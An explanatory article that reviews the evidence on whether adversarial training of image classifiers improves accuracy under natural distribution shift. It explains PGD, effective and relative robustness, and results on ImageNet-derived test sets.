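# Does adversarial training help image classifiers under natural distribution shift?

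## Adversarial training, natural shift and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network today, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Its developers usually test it on held-out pictures from the same source as the training set, and the share it classifies correctly is its clean accuracy. Clean accuracy doesn't measure two well-known weaknesses. First, someone with access to the network can cause a wrong answer by changing a photograph too slightly for the eye to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Second, accuracy falls even without an adversary when the pictures come from a new source or setting, such as a different photographer, a cluttered kitchen, or drawings instead of photographs. When the new pictures are real, unmodified images, their difference from the training set is called a natural distribution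 shift.

Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial examples. It trains the network on images that an algorithm has perturbed, within a set limit, to raise the network's error as much as possible. There are decent reasons to expect that this training would also help under natural shift. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual form and took the weakness to tiny changes as a sign that networks do not learn the underlying concepts robustly. If they are right, training that fixes this weakness should help with other kinds of change too. A network that withstands every small worst-case change might also withstand the small changes that cameras and daylight produce, which are not chosen to cause errors. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution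 Shifts in Image Classification*, describe a similar hope behind robustness research in general, that techniques developed on artificial perturbations will also help on real data.

The main reason to doubt that adversarial training helps under natural shift is that it works only on a small neighbourhood around each training image and gives no assurance about anything outside it. A second photograph of the same chair, taken from the other side of the room, differs from the first in nearly every pixel and by far more than the limit used in training. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, add that such carefully crafted perturbations are unlikely to occur naturally. Some researchers have therefore changed the perturbations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), for example, presents a training method that replaces the fixed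 limit on pixel changes with models of how images vary in practice, learned from data where necessary.

Recent papers still disagree on whether adversarial training helps under distribution shift. The survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) cites a finding that it can lower robustness on certain shifted datasets, while *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025), a paper on audio, cites evidence that it can raise accuracy under several kinds of shift. Some of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things, which is why the definitions below matter.

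### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y of an image x. Adversarial training places a maximisation inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x_j+\delta,\,y_j)$$

The sum runs over the n labelled training images, δ is a perturbation added to the pixel values and chosen separately for each image, and S is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. If the inner maximum is small at some image, no allowed perturbation of that image can fool the network, which is the guarantee Mądry and colleagues wanted.

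The set S is usually a ball containing all perturbations whose norm is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The two most common norms are the l∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, max|δᵢ|, and the l2 norm, which is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A network has lp-norm robustness at an image if its prediction stays correct for every perturbation in the ball. This robustness is a property of the trained network, and adversarial training is one way of trying to achieve it.

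An image file stores each pixel as red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, which researchers commonly rescale to run from 0 to 1. An l∞ budget of ε = 4/255 lets each value change by at most 4 of the 255 steps, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. All the values can change at once, and a typical ImageNet input of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. An l2 budget instead limits the combined size of the changes. With ε = 3 on the 0-to-1 scale, a perturbation can change every value by about 2 steps, or it can turn three pixels from pure black to pure white and leave the rest unchanged. Moving a mug to a different table changes the image by far more than either budget allows.

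### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an l∞ ball, PGD works as follows on one training image.

1. Pick a random starting point inside the ball around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives for each value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
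3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts here, not its size.
4. Project back into the ball: reset any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Update the network's parameters on the perturbed image, with its original label.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

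$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

where Π is the projection. (The name says descent although the loss goes up, because the procedure is descent on the negative of the loss.) On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used l∞ with ε = 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. Seven such steps can carry a value 14 levels from its start, well beyond the 8 allowed, so the projection has real work to do. The seven extra gradient computations per image also make training roughly eight times as expensive. A cheaper alternative, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of size ε and stops. With large budgets, Mądry and colleagues found, networks trained that way overfit to the narrow set of perturbations it produces and have no resistance to PGD.

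Neither half of the procedure is proven to work for real networks. The inner problem has many local maxima, and PGD might miss the highest one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks rarely do much better. For the outer problem, they rely on Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a valid direction for lowering the whole objective. The theorem assumes a smoothness that common network components lack, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under a twenty-step attack. Like most adversarially trained networks, it lost some clean accuracy, which makes results under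 natural shift hard to score.

### Natural and synthetic shift

Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the test set relies only on unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has altered existing images to test robustness. Adversarial examples are synthetic by this definition, and so are the images in ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes ImageNet-C as 19 corruptions applied at increasing severity to the original ImageNet test photographs. The corruptions include noise, blur, simulated weather and compression. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce, and their makers know exactly what changed, but they contain only the changes somebody thought to program.

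Researchers disagree about how deep the division between synthetic and natural robustness goes. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) object to treating it as fundamental. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr and found that performance on artificial blur does track performance on real blur. Taori and colleagues compared many models, controlling for clean accuracy, and found that synthetic robustness predicts natural robustness weakly at best. I think these findings are more compatible than the tone of the exchange suggests, because artificial blur imitates real blur fairly well, but no standard corruption imitates a chair lying on its side in a bathroom.

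### The test sets

Most of the evidence comes from seven test sets that researchers use to test classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million web photographs in 1,000 classes. Four of the sets take their classes from ImageNet. ObjectNet shares only some of its classes with ImageNet. The two video sets have their own broader classes, and researchers map ImageNet's classes to them.

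ImageNetV2 is the mildest of the natural shifts. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's original collection process as closely as they could, using Flickr photos uploaded in a similar period and the same kind of paid annotators. Every classifier they tried was less accurate on the 10,000 new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. They attributed the loss to slightly harder images, because choosing only the easiest candidates restored the old scores almost exactly.

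Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built ObjectNet by paying people to photograph objects in their own homes, with instructions that randomised the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint. The set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. Accuracy on the shared classes is 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. Because the backgrounds are random, ObjectNet directly tests whether a classifier relies on spurious features, which merely correlate with the label in the training data, rather than core features, which determine it.

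Two test sets replace photographs of objects with depictions of them. ImageNet-R, from Hendrycks and colleagues, contains 30,000 renditions of 200 classes: paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, toys and tattoos. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to exclude such pictures. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built ImageNet-Sketch from image searches for black-and-white sketches, with 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. Where a class had too few sketches, they flipped and rotated some of them, so a small part of this natural test set consists of modified images. ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it would be if they shared no images.

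ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs selected with the help of classifiers. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded labelled pictures for 200 classes and discarded everything that a pair of ResNet-50s, a common 50-layer network, classified correctly. This filter left 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, from which people picked 80. The final set has 7,500 images. The word "adversarial" in the title refers to this filtering rather than to pixel perturbations.

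ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust come from video. Shankar and colleagues chose one anchor frame per clip, took up to ten frames on either side, and had four annotators discard any neighbour that did not look similar to its anchor. That left 1,109 anchors in ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 2,030 in YTBB-Robust. Researchers can treat the anchor frames alone as another collection of new photographs. They can also use accuracy on the anchors as clean accuracy and compare it with a stricter score, called pm-10, that counts a clip as correct only if the classifier is right on every frame in the group. Shankar and colleagues note that replacing the group of similar frames with a ball around the anchor turns this definition into that of lp-norm robustness. If adversarial training helps under any natural shift, it is most likely to help here.

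### The baseline trend

Accuracy on ordinary test images confounds any comparison of two classifiers on these sets, because classifiers that do better on ordinary images generally do better on shifted ones too. Recht and colleagues found that this relation is nearly linear for ImageNetV2, where accuracy is about 1.11 times accuracy on the original test set, minus 20.2 points. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

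Taori and colleagues turned this regularity into a yardstick, the baseline trend β. They fit it to standard models only, 78 of them, all trained on the ordinary ImageNet training set with no robustness method and no extra data. Before fitting, they convert both accuracies to the logit scale, on which an accuracy p becomes ln(p/(1−p)). This scale stretches the ends. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors and counts for 0.70, while going from 50% to 51% counts for 0.04. They then fit a straight line

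$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_2)=a\cdot\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_1)+b$$

with acc₁ the clean accuracy and acc₂ the accuracy on the shifted set. Converting the line's output back to a percentage gives β(acc₁), the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model with that clean accuracy.

The line fits some test sets much better than others. The share of variance it explains (r²) is 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on both ObjectNet and the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchors, but 0.83 on the YTBB-Robust anchors, where the classes match ImageNet's poorly. A departure of one or two points from the line is therefore much more notable on ImageNetV2 than on YTBB-Robust.

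The relationship between clean accuracy and ImageNet-A accuracy needs two lines to fit, because the dataset excludes images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. Models with lower clean accuracy than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level ImageNet-A accuracy rises steeply with clean accuracy. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 normally falls in the lower range, where its ImageNet-A score is little evidence of whether adversarial training helped or hurt.

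Adversarially trained models also tend to have low unshifted accuracy, where there are few standard models to fit the trend. The least accurate standard model in the ImageNet comparison is AlexNet, from 2012, at 56.5%. A ResNet-50 trained at l∞ with ε = 8/255 reaches 47.9%, so its predicted shifted accuracy is an extrapolation. For models between 55% and 65%, the prediction depends on AlexNet and a few deliberately tiny networks.

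### Effective and relative robustness

With the trend in place, Taori and colleagues define two quantities. Effective robustness is the distance of a model f above or below the trend:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Relative robustness compares a model f′, trained with some robustness method, with the same model f trained without it:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

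ρ measures whether a model is more accurate on shifted data than its clean accuracy predicts, and τ measures whether it is more accurate on that data than its standard counterpart. The two can have opposite signs.

As an invented example, suppose that the trend on some shifted test set subtracts 0.5 on the logit scale (a = 1, b = −0.5). A standard model has 76% clean accuracy, or 1.15 in logits, so the trend predicts 0.65, or 65.8%, and the model scores exactly that. Adversarial training lowers the same network's clean accuracy to 62%, or 0.49 in logits, so the trend predicts −0.01, or 49.7%. The adversarially trained model scores 51%.

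| Invented example | Clean accuracy | Trend predicts | Shifted accuracy | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 76% | 65.8% | 65.8% | 0 | – |
| Adversarially trained model | 62% | 49.7% | 51% | +1.3 points | −14.8 points |

The standard model is the better choice for the shifted images because it classifies nearly 15 more in every hundred correctly, yet someone who reports only ρ can truthfully write that adversarial training improved robustness to this shift. The +1.3 is also uncertain, because sampling error alone is about one point in either direction on a test set of 10,000 images, the size of ImageNetV2, and two or three points on the smaller video sets.

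Relative robustness misleads in the other direction. If a method raises the same network's clean accuracy from 76% to 80% and leaves it exactly on the trend, the network's shifted accuracy rises to 70.8%, so τ is +5 points and ρ is zero. The gain is useful, but a larger network or a longer training run that reached 80% would have produced it too, and the method has not made the classifier less sensitive to the shift. Taori and colleagues therefore ask for both τ and ρ to be positive, a standard that few of the models they tested meet.

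The more clean accuracy a model loses to adversarial training, the further it must beat the trend to have a positive τ. In the invented example, the adversarially trained model would need more than 65.8% on the shifted images, which is close to impossible on a harder test set when it gets only 62% on clean ones. If the shift were more severe, and the trend subtracted 2 on the logit scale instead of 0.5, the standard model would score 30.0% and the adversarially trained one would be predicted to score 18.1%. It could then have a positive τ by beating the trend by 12 points, while still doing far worse than on clean images. Other things being equal, a positive τ is therefore more plausible on drawings and household scenes than on a careful replica of the original test set.

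## Comparisons of hundreds of trained models on newly collected photographs

Most of the evidence on ordinary photographs comes from models that researchers had already trained and released for other purposes. Taori and colleagues gathered 204 such ImageNet models in 2020 and ran them in 213 test conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. They include the 78 standard models behind the baseline trend. Another 86 have some robustness method behind them, and 30 learned from far more data than the ordinary ImageNet training set. (The three counts add up to 194, so one of them must be slightly off.)

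"Robustness method" here includes networks trained on blurred, noisy or rotated pictures and networks with redesigned layers. Only about a dozen of the 86 models went through adversarial training of the kind Mądry and colleagues proposed, half of them combined with random noise, and all of them come from four research groups. Nine AdvProp models, which learn from clean and perturbed images together, use a weak form of adversarial training and need separate treatment. The comparison therefore shows very well how standard models behave under natural shift, but it includes few adversarially trained models.

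### Results on ImageNetV2

For ImageNetV2, the close replica of the original test set, Taori and colleagues list each model's clean accuracy and effective robustness. The table gives the standard ResNet-50 and the adversarially trained networks without added noise. "Free" adversarial training reduces computation by using each gradient computation for both the attack and the parameter update. Feature denoising adds layers that smooth the network's internal representation of the image.

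| Model | Clean accuracy | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.13% | −0.77 |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarial training with feature denoising | 68.33% | −0.11 |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training with feature denoising | 65.32% | +0.38 |
| ResNet-50, l∞ with ε = 4/255 | 62.42% | +0.53 |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training without denoising | 62.34% | +0.58 |
| ResNet-50, "free" adversarial training | 60.49% | −0.03 |
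| ResNet-50, l∞ with ε = 8/255 | 47.91% | +1.35 |

All of these models lie near the trend, some slightly above it. The six that combine adversarial training with random noise have a ρ between −0.45 and +0.23, and the average ρ over all twelve adversarially trained models is +0.17 points. An adversarially trained network does about as well on ImageNetV2 as a standard network with the same clean accuracy, so it loses about as much accuracy on the new photographs as on the original ones.

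The significance of the small positive values depends on which standard model they are compared with. The standard ResNet-50 in the table is 0.77 points below the trend, so adversarial training at l∞ with ε = 4/255 appears to have raised ρ by 1.3 points. But the collection includes several other ordinary ResNet-50s with nearly the same clean accuracy, and one of them has a ρ of +0.31. Compared with that model, the improvement is only 0.2 points. A reviewer of the paper by Taori and colleagues complained that it never specifies which baseline to use for relative robustness, and the same problem affects any before-and-after comparison of ρ.

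The model trained at l∞ with ε = 8/255 stands out at +1.35. The prediction for it is also an extrapolation, but there is some evidence that the trend continues down to such low clean accuracies. Taori and colleagues repeatedly halved the ImageNet training set, down to one thirty-second (about 40 photographs per class), and trained a ResNet-50 on each portion. Accuracy fell as the portions shrank, but ρ on ImageNetV2 didn't change. Cutting the number of classes didn't change ρ either.

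However, networks that are inaccurate for other reasons often end up above the trend. A ResNet-50 trained only on pictures with repainted textures has 60.2% clean accuracy and a ρ of +1.40. Another, trained on zoom-blurred pictures, has 61.3% and +1.22. A third, trained on out-of-focus pictures, has just 31.9% clean accuracy and still has a ρ of +1.30. None of the three was adversarially trained, and the third has almost no lp-norm robustness, with 9.3% accuracy on average under mild attacks. Training on heavily altered images of many kinds seems to reduce accuracy slightly more on the original test set than on the replica. If so, the +1.35 may have nothing to do with resistance to worst-case perturbations.

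This adversarially trained model would be a poor choice for classifying new photographs. It classifies 47.9% of clean images correctly, while a standard ResNet-50 gets about 63% on ImageNetV2. Even if the model lost no accuracy under the shift, it would still be 15 points behind. A ResNeXt that Taori and colleagues tested, trained on a billion Instagram pictures, has almost the same ρ, +1.54, but its gain is worth having because its clean accuracy is 85.1%.

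### Does lp-norm robustness predict natural robustness?

Taori and colleagues also tested more directly whether a model's resistance to attacks predicts its behaviour under natural shift. They ran PGD for 100 steps with four small budgets: l∞ with ε = 0.5/255 and 2/255, and l2 with ε = 0.1 and 0.5. Because the attacks take a lot of computation, they used only a tenth of the test images for most models. They then fitted a trend for accuracy under attack, as they had for the natural shifts, and computed how far each model was from it. This gives every model two values of effective robustness, one for attacks and one for natural shift.

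Among the non-standard models, the two values are nearly unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05 on ImageNetV2 and −0.26 on ObjectNet. A second calculation in the same paper gives −0.04 and −0.19. Taori and colleagues saw no correlation on ImageNet-A, where they fitted the trend in two pieces.

The −0.26 correlation includes models trained on extra data, which are the main positive outliers under natural shift and have little resistance to attacks. The Instagram-trained ResNeXt, for example, averages 24% under the four attacks, compared with about 60% for the ResNet-50 trained at l∞ with ε = 4/255. Such models lower the correlation regardless of adversarial training's effect, so the −0.26 is not evidence that adversarial training does harm on ObjectNet.

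A high correlation across a mixed collection of models is also a poor guide to cause. Of all the synthetic shifts, artificial brightening has the highest correlation with natural robustness on ImageNetV2, at 0.56. Yet the ResNet-50 that Taori and colleagues trained on brightened images has a ρ of −0.28 there, no better than comparable models. So the correlation for lp-norm robustness could not settle whether adversarial training helps, even if it were strongly positive instead of near zero. The near-zero correlation does rule out using attack benchmarks in place of tests on new photographs, which was a common hope at the time.

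Taori and colleagues also compared only variants of the ResNet-50, which comes closer to isolating the effect of training. Among these, only models trained on more data had consistently positive ρ and τ on the new photographs, and not all of them did. Adversarial training did not make both measures consistently positive on ImageNet-like photographs, but it does better on sketches, artistic renditions and neighbouring video frames.

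### Newer networks with higher clean accuracy

The weak point of these results is the low clean accuracy of the adversarially trained models, but later networks lose less of it. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) present ARES-Bench, a benchmark of 55 models. They adversarially trained twelve of these themselves at l∞ with ε = 4/255, using a three-step attack. The twelve include ResNets and newer designs such as ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, and ViT and Swin, which are transformers that divide the image into patches and pass information between them. The best of the twelve reach 78% clean accuracy or more, and many standard models in that range are available for comparison.

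The table shows the accuracy of five networks in percent, first with standard and then with adversarial training.

| Network | Clean | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 → 66.1 | 63.3 → 53.0 | 17.9 → 9.1 | 0.1 → 2.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2 → 72.4 | 66.9 → 60.0 | 20.0 → 13.0 | 6.4 → 5.4 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 → 73.4 | 61.6 → 60.4 | 13.2 → 12.7 | 11.4 → 8.9 |
| Swin-B | 83.4 → 76.8 | 72.3 → 64.5 | 25.5 → 15.5 | 35.8 → 13.1 |
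| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3 → 78.1 | 74.2 → 66.2 | 27.1 → 17.7 | 41.3 → 14.1 |

ARES-Bench includes standard and adversarially trained versions of fourteen networks, some of which other groups released. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, relative robustness is negative for all fourteen. Liu and colleagues conclude that there is an inherent trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness for a given architecture. They suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape, as human vision does, but that the features they learn generalise poorly to real-world shifts.

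Lower clean accuracy is enough to explain the adversarially trained models' loss on ImageNetV2, as it was for the older models, and this time the comparison doesn't depend on extrapolation. The straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to standard models predicts 66.5% for a model with the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L, and Liu and colleagues measured 66.2%. All twelve of their adversarially trained networks fall slightly below the line, within one point of it, so none has the small positive ρ that some of the older checkpoints had.

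The results on ObjectNet are less clear. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L has almost the same clean accuracy as the standard ResNet-152, but scores 17.7% on ObjectNet against the ResNet's 20.0%. The adversarially trained Swin-S, a smaller version of Swin-B, has almost the same clean accuracy as the standard ResNet-50 and scores 15.3% against 17.9%. The gap nearly disappears among models with lower clean accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 scores 13.0%, and VGG-19, an older standard network with about the same clean accuracy, scores 13.4%.

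ObjectNet randomises backgrounds, so a real penalty of about two points on it would be evidence against the idea that adversarial training stops a network from relying on them. But these pairs compare different architectures, and that alone can produce larger differences. With standard training, ViT-B and ResNet-50 have the same clean accuracy, yet ViT-B scores nearly five points lower on ObjectNet. The safest conclusion is that adversarial training gives no visible advantage on ObjectNet beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

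Absolute scores also depend on how each group runs its tests. ResNet-50 loses 58 points between ImageNet and ObjectNet in ARES-Bench, while Barbu and colleagues reported losses of 40 to 45 points on the shared classes. Two groups also tested an adversarially trained ResNet-152 with feature denoising and about 65.4% clean accuracy on ImageNetV2, almost certainly the same released model. Taori and colleagues place it 0.38 points above their trend, which implies a score near 53%, while Liu and colleagues report 49.0%. This difference of three or four points is larger than any value of ρ in the first table, so differences of a point between two benchmarks deserve little weight.

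### ImageNet-A

On ImageNet-A, adversarial training lowers accuracy for thirteen of the fourteen networks in ARES-Bench. The exception is ResNet-50, whose accuracy rises from 0.1% to 2.6%. This gain is an artefact of the dataset, which was built from images that a standard ResNet-50 misclassified. A ResNet-50 that makes somewhat different mistakes will do better on those images, whatever the reason for the difference.

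Adversarial training sharply lowers the newer networks' accuracy on ImageNet-A, from 41.3% to 14.1% for ConvNeXt-L and from 35.8% to 13.1% for Swin-B. Most of this follows from how steeply ImageNet-A accuracy rises with clean accuracy above ResNet-50's level. Taori and colleagues found that each additional point on ImageNet in this range brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. The slope in ARES-Bench is gentler, but the standard ConvNeXt-L still scores 35 points higher on ImageNet-A than the standard ResNet-152, with 6 points more clean accuracy. Adversarial training removes those 6 points, so a large fall on ImageNet-A is to be expected.

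The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L scores 14.1% on ImageNet-A, while the standard ResNet-152, with the same clean accuracy, scores 6.4%. This gap may come at least partly from architecture, because standard models of different families also differ at similar clean accuracy. A standard ViT-S with 74.4% clean accuracy scores 8.8%, while DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with 74.7%, scores 2.6%. The images are hardest for networks that resemble the one used to select them, so a newer architecture has an advantage under either kind of training.

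The remaining measure, τ, is negative in almost every case, and its magnitude is large for the best networks. Adversarial training is therefore a poor choice for someone who needs accuracy on pictures like these. ImageNet-A is poorly suited to measuring whether adversarial training also changes a network's sensitivity to this kind of shift, and Taori and colleagues found that robustness methods in general had little impact on this dataset.

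### Do adversarially trained models have a trend of their own?

These comparisons all assume that clean accuracy predicts accuracy under shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong correlations between the two on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife camera pictures and a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose. The correlations held across architectures, training settings, training set sizes and lengths of training. They were weaker for some synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images. Clean accuracy is therefore a reasonable baseline for judging accuracy on new photographs, but researchers have to check that the correlation holds for each new shift.

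Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, looked for the same pattern among adversarially trained models. They assembled 706 models, nearly all trained for robustness to lp perturbations. Of these, 396 are CIFAR-10 models trained at l∞ with ε = 8/255, 239 are CIFAR-10 models trained at l2 with ε = 0.5, and only 56 are ImageNet models, trained at l∞ with ε = 4/255. The test conditions include four natural shifts for each dataset (ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R for ImageNet) and 15 synthetic corruptions at five severities.

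For most shifts, a linear fit to clean accuracy explains more than 90% of the variance in these models' shifted accuracy. Exceptions include ImageNet-A and a set of artistic renditions scaled down to CIFAR-10 size. Li and colleagues also found that the correlation on the difficult shifts fell further as they removed weaker models, so the models that depart from the line are mostly strong ones.

Li and colleagues fitted their line only to adversarially trained models, so a good fit doesn't settle whether adversarial training helps. If every such model scored exactly five points below the standard trend on some shift, the line would still fit them perfectly. "Effective robustness" in their paper therefore means doing better than other adversarially trained models, and it isn't comparable with the ρ of Taori and colleagues.

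CARD-Deck, a CIFAR-10 model designed to withstand common corruptions, gives one hint about how the two lines compare. It has 96.5% clean accuracy and almost no resistance to attacks, and it scores 5.4 points above the line for adversarially trained models. But half of the score Li and colleagues use comes from common corruptions, so CARD-Deck's advantage on natural photographs alone may be smaller.

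Li and colleagues also checked whether a model's accuracy under attack on the original test set predicts its ordinary accuracy on shifted images. Among adversarially trained models, they found no evident correlation for CIFAR-10 and only a weak one for ImageNet, so the models that best withstand attacks are not reliably the most accurate on new data. They attribute this to the varied trade-offs between accuracy and robustness that different training recipes make, and to a number of their own CIFAR-10 models that are accurate but not very robust.

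### Does lp-norm robustness itself survive a shift?

*OODRobustBench* mainly tests whether a model that withstands attacks on familiar images also withstands them on shifted ones. Li and colleagues attack the shifted images too, with the same attack budget used in training, and count how many the model still classifies correctly. This is different from testing whether adversarial training improves accuracy on shifted images that haven't been attacked, and reports of the findings can easily confuse the two.

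Adversarially trained models keep some of their resistance to attack under distribution shift. Averaged over natural shifts and corruptions, accuracy under attack falls by 18 points for the CIFAR-10 models trained at l∞ and by 27 points for the ImageNet models. For the best ImageNet model, a Swin-L from Liu and colleagues, accuracy under attack falls from 59.8% to 23.6%, and ordinary accuracy falls from 78.9% to 45.8%. The model therefore keeps about 58% of its ordinary accuracy but only 39% of its accuracy under attack.

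Accuracy under attack on shifted images is also linearly related to accuracy under attack on the original images, and models that are more robust on the original images lose more. Li and colleagues extend this line to a hypothetical ImageNet model that withstands every attack on the original test set, and predict 43% accuracy under attack on shifted data. That figure assumes the line continues well past any existing model, but it suggests that better results on the usual attack benchmarks will not by themselves produce models that are secure in new settings.

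Partial protection against attacks may be very useful to someone who needs it in a new setting, but it is not evidence that adversarial training helps with the shift itself. A model can keep some of its resistance to attacks while classifying fewer unperturbed pictures correctly than a standard model would, as the ResNet-50 trained at l∞ with ε = 4/255 does on ImageNetV2.

### Objections to the comparisons

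The published reviews of Taori and colleagues' paper contain several objections that apply to this whole line of work. One reviewer thought ImageNet was a poor dataset for studying natural variation, because its careful curation limits that variation, and asked for a wider range of data. Miller and colleagues later tested the trend on a somewhat wider range, including satellite and wildlife images. But the comparisons of adversarial training described here all use ImageNet or CIFAR-10 and a handful of test sets derived from them.

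Another reviewer questioned ImageNetV2 as the leading example, arguing that subtle bias in the process of replicating the dataset explains most of the drop in accuracy. If so, the first table is much less informative, because there is hardly any natural shift for models to be robust to. Taori and colleagues answered with evidence that people classify the original and new images about equally well, which suggests that the new images are not simply harder or mislabelled. The reviewer softened the objection but still preferred ObjectNet as the main example. I agree for adversarial training in particular, because ObjectNet's unfamiliar backgrounds and viewpoints are closer to what supporters of adversarial training hoped it would help with.

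A third objection is that the paper doesn't show that its trend, a straight line on the logit scale, is the best way to allow for clean accuracy, and ImageNet-A needed two lines. The 78 models behind the fit are also all convolutional networks, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, and a transformer might depart from their trend for reasons unrelated to adversarial training. Among networks that Liu and colleagues had trained against the same l∞ budget of 4/255, Li and colleagues found that ViT-B was 1.8 points above the line for adversarially trained models and ResNet-152 was 1.7 points below it, a gap of 3.5 points between architectures. On ImageNetV2, the adversarially trained models of Taori and colleagues differ from the standard trend by less than half of that gap.

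Released models differ in training length, image augmentations and starting weights as well as architecture. Liu and colleagues, for instance, found that adversarial training works better when it starts from a network already trained on a larger dataset. Comparing such a model with a standard model that didn't start this way mixes the benefit of the extra data with the effect of adversarial training. An observed ρ near zero could therefore reflect a small benefit of adversarial training cancelled by a worse training recipe, or a small harm offset by a better one. Telling these apart requires pairs of networks trained identically except for the adversarial perturbations.

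Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data together with nuisance features, which carry no information about the correct label, can break the relation between clean and shifted accuracy. They can even reverse it, so that models with higher clean accuracy do worse on the shifted data. For a linear classifier, they prove a lower bound on the error under shift, showing when the noise and nuisance features make that error large. On a shift of this kind, the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, which accounts for most of the results on ImageNetV2, would no longer predict a loss on the shifted images, and a standard model would be a much less obvious choice. None of the photograph collections discussed here behaves that way, but a hospital or factory with badly labelled training data can't assume that its own images will follow the ImageNet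 pattern.

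## Sketches, artistic renditions and video frames as exceptions

Adversarially trained networks perform well above the baseline trend on drawings and other artistic renditions, and on neighbouring video frames. On renditions, some are also more accurate than their standard counterparts, which almost never happens on ordinary photographs. On video frames, they usually lose less accuracy than expected but remain less accurate than standard networks.

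### Feature-denoising networks on renditions

Taori and colleagues also ran their collection of released models on ImageNet-R. Among the models without extra training data, an adversarially trained network with feature denoising has the highest ρ, at +22.7 points. Its τ is also positive, at +5.7 points, so it passes both tests. Its clean accuracy is low enough that the trend predicts a score 17 points below that of its standard counterpart. On ImageNetV2, the networks from the same research group all stayed within 0.6 points of the trend.

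Taori and colleagues report the same pattern on ImageNet-Sketch, with substantial ρ and τ for the same three networks, but they give no separate figures for it. The two datasets share some drawings, so this is only partial confirmation.

Xie, Wu and colleagues developed feature denoising after noticing that perturbations too small to see in the pixels grow into strong, meaningless activity in a network's inner layers (*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, 2018). For each position in a layer, their denoising blocks compute a weighted average of values from across the image, then add the result to the original value to preserve useful detail. They trained these networks only on perturbed images, at l∞ with ε = 16/255, using a 30-step attack that pushed each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of a plain ResNet-152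 by almost 17 points, and the denoising blocks recovered about three of them. The blocks made no significant difference in networks trained on clean images.

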